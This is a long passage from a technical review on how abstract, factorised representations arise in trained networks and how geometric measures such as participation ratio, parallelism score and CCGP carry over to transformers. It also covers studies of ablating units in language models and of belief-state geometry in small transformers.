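Training a network on a single output label does not push it to keep several variables apart. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, examined the effect of adding labels. They scrambled five continuous latent variables, the hidden quantities that generate the inputs, into a sparse input code with a participation ratio of about 190. A readout trained on one half of the latent space generalised much less well to the other half. They then trained a second network on this input to perform several binary classifications at once, each defined by a randomly oriented flat boundary through the five-dimensional latent space.

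With one task, the representation in the layer before the output collapsed onto a single direction. With more tasks than latent variables, it became abstract, as measured by a version of CCGP that uses new boundaries and holds out half of the latent space. Accuracy on the held-out half passed 90% at eight tasks. At nine tasks, a linear regression trained on one half also predicted the *values* of the variables in the other half well ($r^2$ above 0.8), even though the network's training labels had only indicated which side of a boundary each input fell on.

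The reason is the dimensionality of the targets. Fifteen flat boundaries through a five-dimensional space give 15 labels, but the labels are correlated and vary along only about five directions. In general, $P$ such tasks on $D$ variables have targets with about $\min(P, D)$ dimensions. Training strengthens the part of the hidden activity that matches the targets, so a code with about five dimensions comes to dominate and serves all 15 tasks.

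If this is right, training on many tasks should not produce an abstract code when the tasks' labels have nothing in common. Johnston and Fusi divided each latent variable into two or three ranges, which cuts the space into 32 or 243 chambers, and assigned each chamber to a category at random. Training on 15 of these grid tasks did not produce an abstract code. But when they combined 15 flat-boundary tasks with more than 45 grid tasks, the code remained strongly abstract, with smaller nonlinear components for the grid tasks. This resembles the compromise that Bernardi and colleagues found in monkeys.

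Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, proved part of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the labels are exactly the latent binary variables and all their combinations are equally common, the network has a PS of 1 at every global minimum of its error plus a penalty on large weights, even when the inputs have no structure of their own. This is compatible with the ReLU results of Alleman and colleagues because training from a random start may not reach a global minimum. Vafidis and Bhargava (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, gave a similar guarantee for systems that accumulate noisy evidence over time and confirmed its predictions in recurrent networks.

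*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) reports that ordinary multi-task training recovers a linear combination of the latent variables rather than putting each variable in its own unit. In that study, recovering the individual variables requires an extra constraint, a layer whose units compete to be active.

### Pretraining on the parts of a task

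In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) deliberately increased abstraction in networks and tested whether the networks could then combine familiar rules in new ways. Each context in their task combined one of four logical rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules, giving 64 contexts. For example, a participant might have to decide whether two stimuli were both red and answer with a particular finger.

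The networks had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. Some first learned the rules one at a time, some learned simple pairings of two rules, and some did both. The researchers then tested them, without further training, on the full three-rule task, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on the full task | PS compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | – |
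| Single rules | 32% | Higher |
| Pairs of rules | 71% | Higher, and above single rules |
| Both | 92% | Higher, but no significant gain over pairs |

During the combined pretraining, PS and accuracy on the full task rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that abstraction directly helped the networks generalise. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because almost anything that improves steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. In the last two rows of the table, accuracy also rises by 21 points without a significant rise in PS, so the networks must have learned something else that improved accuracy. A better test would change PS while holding the amount of training fixed.

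The researchers also computed PS from functional MRI (fMRI) scans of people performing the task, using small volumes of brain tissue in place of single units. In the regions where PS was significant, it averaged 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. The sensory regions were mainly higher visual areas and areas that direct visual attention, the logical regions were mostly frontal and parietal, and the motor regions were in the cortex that handles movement and touch. In a pretrained network with three hidden layers, PS peaked in a similar order, from sensory rules in the first layer to motor rules in the last two. The fMRI values are far below 1, the score of a perfect code, but scanner noise lowers PS, so we can't use them to measure how much the brain mixes the rules.

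### Lazy and rich learning

Even with the inputs, labels and activation function fixed, the size of the initial weights can determine the geometry. Large initial weights favour lazy learning, in which the weights into the hidden layer barely change. The hidden layer remains a random, high-dimensional expansion of the input, and training mostly adjusts the readout. Small initial weights favour rich learning, in which the hidden layer changes substantially and takes on the structure of the task.

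Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, trained networks to classify a blob's position in an image by its horizontal coordinate in one context and its vertical coordinate in the other. Networks with large initial weights ("lazy" networks) represented both coordinates in both contexts. Networks with small initial weights ("rich" networks) compressed the irrelevant coordinate in each context and placed the two relevant ones along perpendicular directions. The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but they needed eight principal components to keep their full accuracy. The rich networks needed three and tolerated more noise in the input.

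So a researcher who finds the irrelevant coordinate in the hidden layer can't conclude that the task requires it, and the same is true of selectivity. In their review of this kind of task, Ostojic and Fusi describe how lazy learning leaves units with random mixed selectivity, whereas rich learning can make them purely selective. In both cases the units form two groups based on their connections, each passing on one of the inputs, but the groups are visible in the activity only in the rich case.

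Flesch and colleagues also scanned people who judged pictures of trees by their leaves in one context and their branches in another. Activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex fitted the rich pattern better than the lazy one. In a reanalysis of Mante and colleagues' recordings, one monkey showed strong evidence of perpendicular codes, while the other's activity was strongly biased towards one of the two inputs. Such a match shows that the brain's code resembles what rich learning produces, but it is much weaker evidence about how the brain acquired that code, since an adult does not begin an experiment with small random weights.

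PS also depends on when it is measured. In the linear theory of Yang and colleagues, PS can rise above its final value during training and then decline. With smaller initial weights, it comes closer to 1 and stays there longer. A network could therefore still look perfectly factorised when training stops, even if its inputs and targets imply that PS would fall with further training.

### Different routes to the same capacity

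Lazy and rich are the ends of a scale, and two rich networks can still differ. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, track the clouds of activation vectors that belong to different classes, which they call manifolds. Suppose we project the clouds at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions, and at each stage try to separate a random half of the classes from the rest with a linear readout. Compact, well-spaced clouds remain separable in few dimensions. Manifold capacity is roughly the number of classes divided by the smallest number of dimensions that suffices. It depends on the clouds' radius $R$, which is their spread relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and on their dimension $D$:

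$$\text{capacity} \approx \frac{1 + 1/R^2}{D}.$$

Clouds with radius 1 and dimension 10 have a capacity of 0.2, as do clouds with radius 0.5 and dimension 25.

Capacity rose more in networks that the researchers had set up for richer learning, both in small networks and in image classifiers. In moderately rich networks, it rose because both the radius and the dimension shrank, while in very rich ones the radius grew again but a lower dimension made up for it. In one image classifier, the geometry went through at least four stages, even though accuracy levelled off early.

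Chou and colleagues then trained recurrent networks of 300 units on laboratory tasks such as perceptual decisions and delayed matching. They varied the rank of the initial recurrent connections, which is the number of independent directions in which those connections can drive the activity. Networks with low initial rank started with a lower capacity and gained more during training, so they count as richer learners. All the networks finished with about the same capacity, but those with low initial rank had clouds with a larger radius and a lower dimension than those with high initial rank. The tasks were the same, so the difference in dimension between the finished networks came from their initial connections.

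Capacity measures how easily a readout can separate labelled classes, so it can't show whether the variables behind those classes are factorised. Very high capacity for the trained classes can even come with worse performance on other classes. When the researchers used image classifiers trained on ten classes to tell apart a different set of 100, accuracy improved with richer learning up to a point and then dropped sharply, while accuracy on the original ten kept improving. This fits Johnston and Fusi's single-task networks, which lost information the task did not require.

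### Rewards, labels and text

The systems that researchers compare with these measures learned from very different signals.

| Learner | What the feedback specifies | What else shapes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey trained on one task | Whether an action earned a reward | Everything the animal learned before |
| Recurrent network trained on a few tasks | The correct output, often at every time step | Chosen inputs, initial weights, activation function |
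| Language model in pretraining | The next token of a text | Which variables occur together in the text |
| Language model in fine-tuning | A model answer, a preferred answer or a reward | The code left by pretraining |

Whether a network learns from labels or from reward seems to matter less to its code than the number of tasks and what they have in common. When Johnston and Fusi trained their network by reinforcement learning, it failed to learn some of the tasks, but its code still became abstract at around ten tasks.

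An animal's earlier experience is harder to reproduce in a network. Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys learned a single task, but their neural activity did not collapse onto one direction as it did in the single-task networks. The monkeys had to anticipate a reward as well as choose an action, which amounts to two labels, and they had years of other experience before the experiment. In Ito and colleagues' experiment, adults scored 84% in contexts they had never practised, while networks without pretraining stayed close to chance. A network trained only on the experimental task is therefore a poor substitute for a monkey or a person, and differences in their geometry may reflect earlier learning.

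Nobody chooses a language model's training labels to match the latent variables. Next-token prediction might still favour abstract codes if it acts like a very large set of tasks with shared variables. But many continuations depend on particular combinations of variables, as in the grid tasks. Only experiments on text with known hidden factors can show which effect is stronger. Yang and colleagues add that each next token is a sample from a range of possible ones, so $\nu_y$ may be well above zero. The geometry would then depend more on regularities in the text itself.

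The dimensionality of language models' representations also changes during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured this as the exponential of the eigenvalue entropy, using the last token of many texts. In the Pythia and OLMo models, dimensionality collapsed early in pretraining, then grew two- to threefold while the models learned the statistics of short phrases. It later shrank as they got better at questions that require longer context, and in one OLMo model the cycle seemed to begin again.

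Fine-tuning could raise or lower dimensionality. In a model with 8 billion parameters, dimensionality rose when the model was trained on example answers or on pairs of better and worse answers, and fell when it was rewarded for answers that a program could check. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed such a change. *GRRR* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning both leave the singular values of the weight matrices (how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs along different directions) almost unchanged, even when the models behave differently.

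Several inferences that work for a network with known labels therefore fail for a language model. In Bernardi and colleagues' digit network, a high CCGP for parity was good evidence that training had created an abstract code for parity, because parity was one of the labels and the images were not arranged by parity. In a language model, a high CCGP might only reflect parallel directions already present in the input word vectors. Comparing the layer with the input vectors and with an untrained copy of the model would help distinguish these two explanations.

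A low PS is just as ambiguous. The model may not use the variable, but it could also be a lazy network, which uses variables without factorising them, or its outputs may depend on combinations of variables, which can require mixing. A drop in dimensionality after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model has reorganised around the new task, since different kinds of feedback push dimensionality in opposite directions. As with the raised code, variance is a poor guide to importance, partly because features that are easy to learn can account for a disproportionate share of it. Li and colleagues found that removing the 50 directions with the most variance left a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on science questions at 97%, while keeping only those 50 reduced it to 31%.

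## What changes when the measures are applied to transformers?

Language models differ from the recurrent networks in both architecture and training. The formulas for dimensionality, selectivity and factorisation still work, but a transformer has no single state vector to apply them to. A few of its activations can be thousands of times larger than the rest, and a unit does not mean the same thing in every part of the model.

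### Looking back at earlier tokens

Suppose the cue for the rule comes first, then twenty filler tokens, then the stimulus. If no readout of any kind can recover the rule from a recurrent network's hidden state halfway through the filler, the network no longer stores the rule.

A transformer can fetch the rule when it needs it. At position $t$, an attention head adds

$$\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, W h_s$$

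to the residual stream, where $h_s$ is the vector at position $s$, $W$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies, and the weights $\alpha_{ts}$ are positive and add up to 1. The model computes these weights from the vectors themselves, so a head at the stimulus can give nearly all its weight to the cue. The rule then passes straight from the cue to the stimulus, and the vectors at the filler tokens need not contain it. A probe on the filler tokens could perform at chance in a model that follows the rule perfectly.

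A negative result at one position is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be in a recurrent network, whether the measure is CCGP, PS, dimensionality or ordinary decoding. The closest equivalent of a recurrent network's hidden state is the whole set of vectors that later tokens can draw on. With 4,000 vectors of 4,096 units each, that set contains about 16 million numbers, far too many to treat as one activation vector. The search for fixed points doesn't carry over directly either, because each layer has its own weights and acts once per token.

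Researchers can repeat the measurement at every layer and position, then intervene by replacing the vector at the cue with the one from a prompt that has the other rule. If the swap changes the answer at layer 10 but not at layer 15, the information probably moved to other positions between those layers.

Information that attention moves between tokens may also lie in directions that the output ignores. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer language models and found that attention wrote nearly at right angles to the final answer at every layer. Turning the vectors that attention copies by 10 degrees towards the output directions did 64 times as much damage as a random turn of the same size. When Oskin removed the averaging between tokens, the two turns did about equal damage. A likely reason is that averaging along the output directions would blur the predictions of neighbouring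 tokens. The memory rings in Driscoll and colleagues' recurrent networks also lay outside the output directions until the signal to respond.

### The choice of token

To get one point per text, researchers usually take the vector at the last token or the average over all tokens. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used the last token to find units that respond to language, but the average to find units for arithmetic and for reasoning about other people's beliefs. If a variable shifts the vector of only one token in a 50-token story, it shifts the average by a fiftieth as much, so averaging can hide it. The last token avoids this dilution, but its vector also reflects the last word itself, which is why Osman and colleagues' texts clustered by final word.

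Token position can also be a confound. If prompts for rule 2 are longer than prompts for rule 1, a probe for the rule may be detecting the position of the last token instead. Researchers can avoid this by using prompts of equal length that end in the same word. If that is impractical, they can treat position as another task variable and test whether a readout trained at some positions works at others, as in CCGP.

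The first token needs separate treatment. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In these models, the first token's vector becomes extremely long, often within the first few layers. Its length reached 1,000 to 10,000 in the six models they compared most closely. At the same layers, the eigenvalue entropy over the tokens of a prompt collapsed. Changes in length and changes in entropy correlated at −0.9 on average.

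They then tested the cause by removing the first MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the vector grows in several stages, they had to intervene at each stage to eliminate the effect.

The mid-layer dip that Skean and colleagues found within prompts is therefore likely to come from one very long vector, which is enough to produce the dip even if a prompt's tokens don't move closer together. Studies that use the last token of many texts leave that vector out, so they can find a rise in dimensionality at the same layers.

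Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the long vector serves to create attention sinks, in which many heads in the middle layers give most of their attention to the first token. These heads copy almost nothing from that token, so they add little to the stream. When the researchers prevented the vector from growing, the sinks disappeared. However, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites a modified attention formula that removes the sinks but leaves the extreme values in place, so researchers have to inspect the activations directly even when a model has no sinks.

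Researchers can usually leave the first token out of the analysis. Many models start every prompt with the same special token. With causal attention, where each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, this first token's vector is identical for every prompt, so it cannot encode any task variable.

### Extreme values and the participation ratio

A single long vector can dominate the participation ratio. If 99 tokens have vectors of length 1, spread evenly over 50 directions, their participation ratio is 50. Adding a first token whose vector is 100 times as long and points in a new direction lowers the ratio to 1.02, and subtracting the mean barely changes this. In general, if one direction has a share $p$ of the variance, the participation ratio is at most $1/p^2$, however many other directions the activity fills.

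Leaving out the first token removes only some of the extreme values. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes massive activations, which occur at particular tokens, from outlier dimensions, which are units with extreme values for most inputs. Outlier dimensions therefore also affect analyses of last tokens.

The size of the distortion varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of models like this, one or two principal components were enough to explain 50 to 90% of the variance. In Llama 3 8B and an OLMo model, the largest activations were only 30 to 40, and explaining that much variance took hundreds of components. A difference in dimensionality between the two groups would therefore mostly reflect their extreme activations.

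*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder case. The unit with the most variance held about 9% of the total on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. A 9% share limits the participation ratio to about 123, and a 17% share limits it to about 35, so even moderate outliers could matter in a wide layer.

Researchers can recompute a measure after reducing the influence of the extremes. *Latent Performance Profiling* limited the values of the five most variable units to within three standard deviations of their means. Oskin removed the five principal components with the most variance and checked whether a result still held. Researchers can also divide each unit's values by their standard deviation, but this makes the geometry depend on the choice of axes, as in the three-unit example.

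Rescaling every unit is a correction that some measures hardly need. In three small language models, *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measured how much of the structure in the deepest layer came from the interaction between a word and its part of speech. The shares were 9.5%, 12.2% and 10.4%, with or without rescaling. This may not hold for the participation ratio, which squares each direction's share of the variance.

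Removing extreme units from the model, rather than just from the analysis, can impair its predictions. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling 24 parameters tied to one outlier dimension increased the prediction error of RoBERTa, an early transformer, almost fourfold. Disabling the same number of parameters for randomly chosen units had almost no effect. In newer models, *Not a nuisance* traces the outlier dimensions of the last layer to a simple strategy of predicting frequent words. Because these units are part of the computation, an analysis that excludes them describes only the remaining activity.

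### Stream units and MLP units

The axes of the residual stream have no built-in meaning. We can rotate every vector in the stream by the same rotation $Q$, rotate everything the layers write in the same way, and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from the stream. A layer that computed $W_{\text{in}}h$ now computes

$$(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top)(Qh) = W_{\text{in}}h,$$

so the model's answers are the same. (This ignores the rescaling step, which in some models treats the axes slightly differently.) But the individual coordinates of the stream have changed, and a unit that responded only to the rule may now respond to a mixture of variables.

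In an MLP's hidden layer, as in the recurrent networks, the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so we cannot rotate the units without changing what the layer computes. A selective MLP unit is therefore a feature of the model's mechanism in a way that a selective residual stream unit is not.

Two of Oskin's models, trained from different random starting points, had similar output directions, but after Oskin aligned these, the directions for intermediate concepts were 89.7 degrees apart on average. Unrelated directions would be about 91 degrees apart, and repeated measurements within one network differed by about 20 degrees. Concept directions also turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. A readout fitted at one layer may therefore fail at another even if the information is still there, so researchers should refit it at each layer.

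Training can still give some stream axes a special role. Outlier dimensions line up with individual units, which would be unlikely if the axes were completely arbitrary. The optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, seems to contribute. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring particular axes, instead of the standard optimiser, Adam. The trained model lacked the usual outliers.

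As in the three-unit example, rotating the residual stream would change how many units count as pure or mixed, but not the geometry. Looking inside the modules makes more sense for studying selectivity, because the output of a whole block combines the contributions of attention and the MLP. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) does this in its search for grammar units.

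MLP units can be highly selective. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, classified a unit as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations occurred in Tamil-script passages. In a model trained mainly on Tamil, 44% of the active units met this criterion, compared with 14% in each of three Gemma 4 models and 2.5% in a Gemma 4 network with random weights. The 2.5% is the baseline rate without any learning. Because the criterion considers only the 20 strongest activations, a unit that meets it could also respond, less strongly, to English.

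### Superposition

A mixed unit in a transformer may have little to do with the nonlinear mixing that Rigotti and colleagues found in monkeys. A stream with $d$ units has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but a language model may need to represent many more properties of text, or features. It can do so through superposition, which uses directions that are only roughly perpendicular and works as long as few features are present at once.

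Take three features and two units, with the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read out a feature, we take the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and compare the result with a threshold of 0.25.

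| Features present | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readouts are right unless all three features are present, because their directions then cancel out. If the three almost never occur together in the training text, the model gains a third feature with little loss of accuracy.

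Both units mix the features, but each activation is a weighted sum with no product term, so the units have linear mixed selectivity as defined earlier. Superposition represents more features than the activity has dimensions, whereas nonlinear mixing adds dimensions beyond the number of variables. With two units, the participation ratio cannot exceed 2, so it cannot be used to count the features.

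The two are harder to tell apart after a nonlinear step. Suppose an MLP unit receives the first coordinate, $f_1 - f_2/2 - f_3/2$, where each $f$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and sets negative values to zero. With feature 3 absent, its activation is 1 for feature 1 alone, 0 for feature 2 alone and 0.5 for both. If the unit added its separate responses to the two features, its activation for both would be 1, so an ANOVA would find an interaction and label the unit nonlinear mixed. But the interaction could be only interference between stored features and play no role in combining them for the task.

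The neuroscientist's habit of presenting every combination of variables can make such interference look more important than it is, because the design includes combinations that the model hardly ever meets in text. A check is to compare the interaction in the crossed prompts with its size in ordinary text, and to test whether the output depends on it. (Sparse autoencoders, which a later section describes, try to recover the separate features.)

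Sparse probing offers some evidence about how models store features in MLP units. It fits a linear readout limited to $k$ units, often just one, and checks how accuracy grows with $k$. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the Pythia models. In the early layers, they found units that each responded to many unrelated word combinations, so a readout had to combine several units to pick out a phrase such as "social security". In the middle layers, some single units seemed dedicated to a broad context, such as French text. The method measures how concentrated the decodable information is, but like any probe, it does not show whether the model uses the selected units.

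### Does the task depend on selective units?

In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They measured each unit's selectivity by comparing its average activation for its preferred class with its average for all other classes, then silenced units and measured the loss of accuracy. Selectivity predicted this loss poorly. This can happen because a highly selective unit can have weak outgoing connections or duplicate what other units do, and an unselective unit can contribute heavily to many classes.

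AlKhamissi and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion for language models. They used a localiser, a short test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a person's brain. The test contrasts 240 sentences with 240 lists of non-words, all 12 words long. They used a $t$-test to compare the size of each unit's activations in the two conditions, covering every unit in the residual stream after every block. Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks of 4,096 units, so they ranked 131,072 units. They then ablated the top-ranked units by setting their activations to zero, and compared the damage with the damage from ablating three random sets of the same size.

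Across ten models, the average score on three language benchmarks was 73.3 before ablation. Removing the top 1% of units reduced it to 44.8, while removing a random 1% reduced it only to 70.9. Removing just the top 0.125% reduced it to 61.0, compared with 73.1 for random units, though Llama 3.1 8B lost less than two points at that level. With the top 1% removed, several models could no longer continue "The quick brown fox" sensibly.

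The same method gave mixed results for reasoning. The researchers contrasted hard and easy arithmetic for mathematics, and ten stories about a character's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph for theory of mind. Ablation had the expected specific effect in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for theory of mind.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that the language localiser may have found outlier units. These have up to 20 times the activation of other units in the same layer, and disturbing them harms a model in general. Setting them to zero is also destructive because their activations are rarely near zero in normal use. The localiser could select such units because sentences and non-words differ in how common their tokens are, and some outlier units help to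 predict frequent words. A large activation alone does not produce a high $t$ value, which is relative to the unit's variability. Random sets of units are a weak control because they contain few outliers. A stronger control would match the random units to the selected ones in typical activation.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) addressed part of the objection in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which differ far less than sentences and non-words do. They selected the top 1% of stream units for each phenomenon separately in two halves of the data, and the two selections overlapped by 63 to 95%. When they instead split grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups, the overlap was 1.03%, about chance level, so the method does not simply pick the same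 extreme units every time.

Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.8% in a DeepSeek model to 20.9% in a Gemma model. Phenomena whose units were more consistent across the two halves did not show larger ablation effects, so reliable selectivity was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the units.

The reasoning localisers did worse in a larger test. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied them to 11 language models and five vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the top 1% of units did no more damage than ablating random units. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the *least* active units did significantly more damage than either. Ablating units from the arithmetic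 localiser also harmed performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than ablating units from the theory-of-mind localiser did. Twenty stories are very few for ranking more than 100,000 units, so the results are stronger evidence against these localisers than against the existence of specialised units.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose units by their estimated effect on the answer instead of their selectivity. Each problem came with an alternative version that had a different correct answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. If $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are MLP unit $i$'s activations for the two versions, and $m$ is the model's preference for the original answer, the unit's score is

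$$(a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}.$$

The first factor is a kind of selectivity, since it is zero for a unit that responds equally to both versions. The second measures how sensitive the answer is to the unit. A selective unit with no influence on the answer therefore scores zero, though a localiser would still select it.

The researchers did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They took the top 0.1% of units for one task and replaced their activations with those from the alternative versions while the model performed another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were not. Because the researchers selected and tested the units on different tasks, the selection did not guarantee the drop in accuracy.

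| Study | Selected units | Effect of ablating them | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Stream, sentences against non-words | 28.5 points lower | 2.4 points lower for random units |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Stream, grammatical against ungrammatical | 7.6% lower | 1.7% lower for random units |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Stream, two reasoning contrasts | No greater than for random units | Least active units sometimes worse |
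| Han and colleagues | MLP, estimated effect on the answer | 25.9% lower within the domain | 2.5% lower in other domains |

Han and colleagues also got similar results when they set the units to zero, so their gentler form of ablation does not explain why their findings differ from those of Jamaa and colleagues. Selecting units by effect, using MLP units, testing more tasks and using generally larger models could all have contributed. Running both selection methods on the same MLP units would show how much the selection method matters.

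The amount of specialisation researchers find also depends on how they define it. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to perform a task, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Circuits for different grammatical and word-meaning tasks shared few connections with each other, hardly more than with circuits for reasoning or factual recall. Yet the grammatical and word-meaning circuits performed each other's tasks better than they performed the reasoning and recall tasks. Two circuits can evidently do similar work with mostly different connections, so overlap between sets of units can underestimate what two tasks have in common.

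*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found a similar dependence on method in 17 models, where the formula used to score units changed which language could be localised and how cleanly. Ablating units selected for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating units selected for English harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

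## Do small transformers keep known hidden factors in separate subspaces?

Researchers can train small transformers on artificial text generated by hidden processes they designed. Because they know the variables behind this text, unlike those behind ordinary text, they can derive from theory what an ideal predictor must track and how many dimensions different ways of encoding it would occupy.

### Hidden states and beliefs

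A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Mess3 is an HMM with three states and three tokens. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.6, and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

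An observer who sees only the tokens can at best know the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is the belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row, and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving between each pair of states while emitting token $x$, then Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

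where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Starting from equal probabilities, token 1 changes the belief to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). Another token 1 makes it (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), whereas token 2 makes it (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

Two texts that lead to the same belief give every continuation the same probability, so the belief is all a perfect predictor needs from the past. Three probabilities that add up to 1 have two degrees of freedom, so the possible beliefs lie in a triangle. For Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal pattern within that triangle.

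In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 text and used linear regression to predict the belief state from the 64 units of the final layer. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even for inputs left out of the fit. When the researchers assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not find fractals in just any high-dimensional data.

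For Mess3, the belief state is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so a network that represents one also represents the other. To separate them, the researchers used a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR, where several different belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between points in the network's representation matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). But this required combining activations from all the layers, because the final layer had lost some of the distinctions between belief states.

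According to *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, a transformer's first attention layer applies a restricted version of the update formula in parallel across tokens, and later layers refine the result. A transformer cannot apply the formula one token at a time because it has no stored state to update.

### Adding or multiplying dimensions

Suppose the text comes from two independent processes, or factors, with two hidden states each. Let $p$ be the probability that the first factor is in its second state, and $q$ the same for the other factor. A factorised code represents $p$ and $q$ separately. A joint code represents the probabilities of all four combinations of states:

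$$pq,\quad p(1-q),\quad (1-p)q,\quad (1-p)(1-q).$$

The four joint probabilities add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. Up to a linear transformation, the joint code is $(p, q, pq)$, which is the factorised code with the product $pq$ added. When both states are certain, the factorised code gives the four corners of a square and the joint code gives the four corners of a tetrahedron. These are the two extremes of the three-unit code $(a, b, c\,ab)$.

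The difference grows quickly with more factors. Five factors with three states each have $3^5 = 243$ combinations, so a joint code varies in 242 dimensions, while a factorised code needs two dimensions per factor, or 10 in total.

If the factors are independent given the tokens, the factorised code loses no information, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint ones. Ten numbers then determine every point in either code, so both have an intrinsic dimension of 10. Even a perfect nearest-neighbour estimate would be the same for both, so only a measure of linear dimensions can distinguish them.

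### Five factors behind 433 tokens

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions with three Mess3 factors and two Bloch Walk factors. A Bloch Walk has no finite set of hidden states, but its equivalent of a belief also varies in two dimensions. At each step, a Mess3 factor emits one of three sub-tokens, and a Bloch Walk factor emits one of four. Each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ combinations becomes a single token, and a start marker brings the vocabulary to 433.

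The network receives only the token's number. Under one numbering, token 347 stands for the sub-tokens 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3 and shares four of them with token 345, but the input doesn't show this overlap. The network has to learn it from which tokens tend to follow which.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 120 units in its residual stream on sequences of eight tokens. Linear regression on the final layer recovered the belief geometry of all five factors, with errors that fell throughout training. This shows that the beliefs about each factor are present, but it doesn't show which of the two codes the network uses, because the joint code also contains each factor's beliefs in linear form.

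The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance does distinguish the two codes. This number, calculated from the true beliefs, is 10 for the factorised code and 135 for the joint one. The network's number started at about 100, dropped below 10 early in training, and settled at 11.

A network with 120 units could not have held the full joint code, which needs 242 dimensions, so wider networks were a better test. With 480 units, the variance was still concentrated as the factorised code predicts. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

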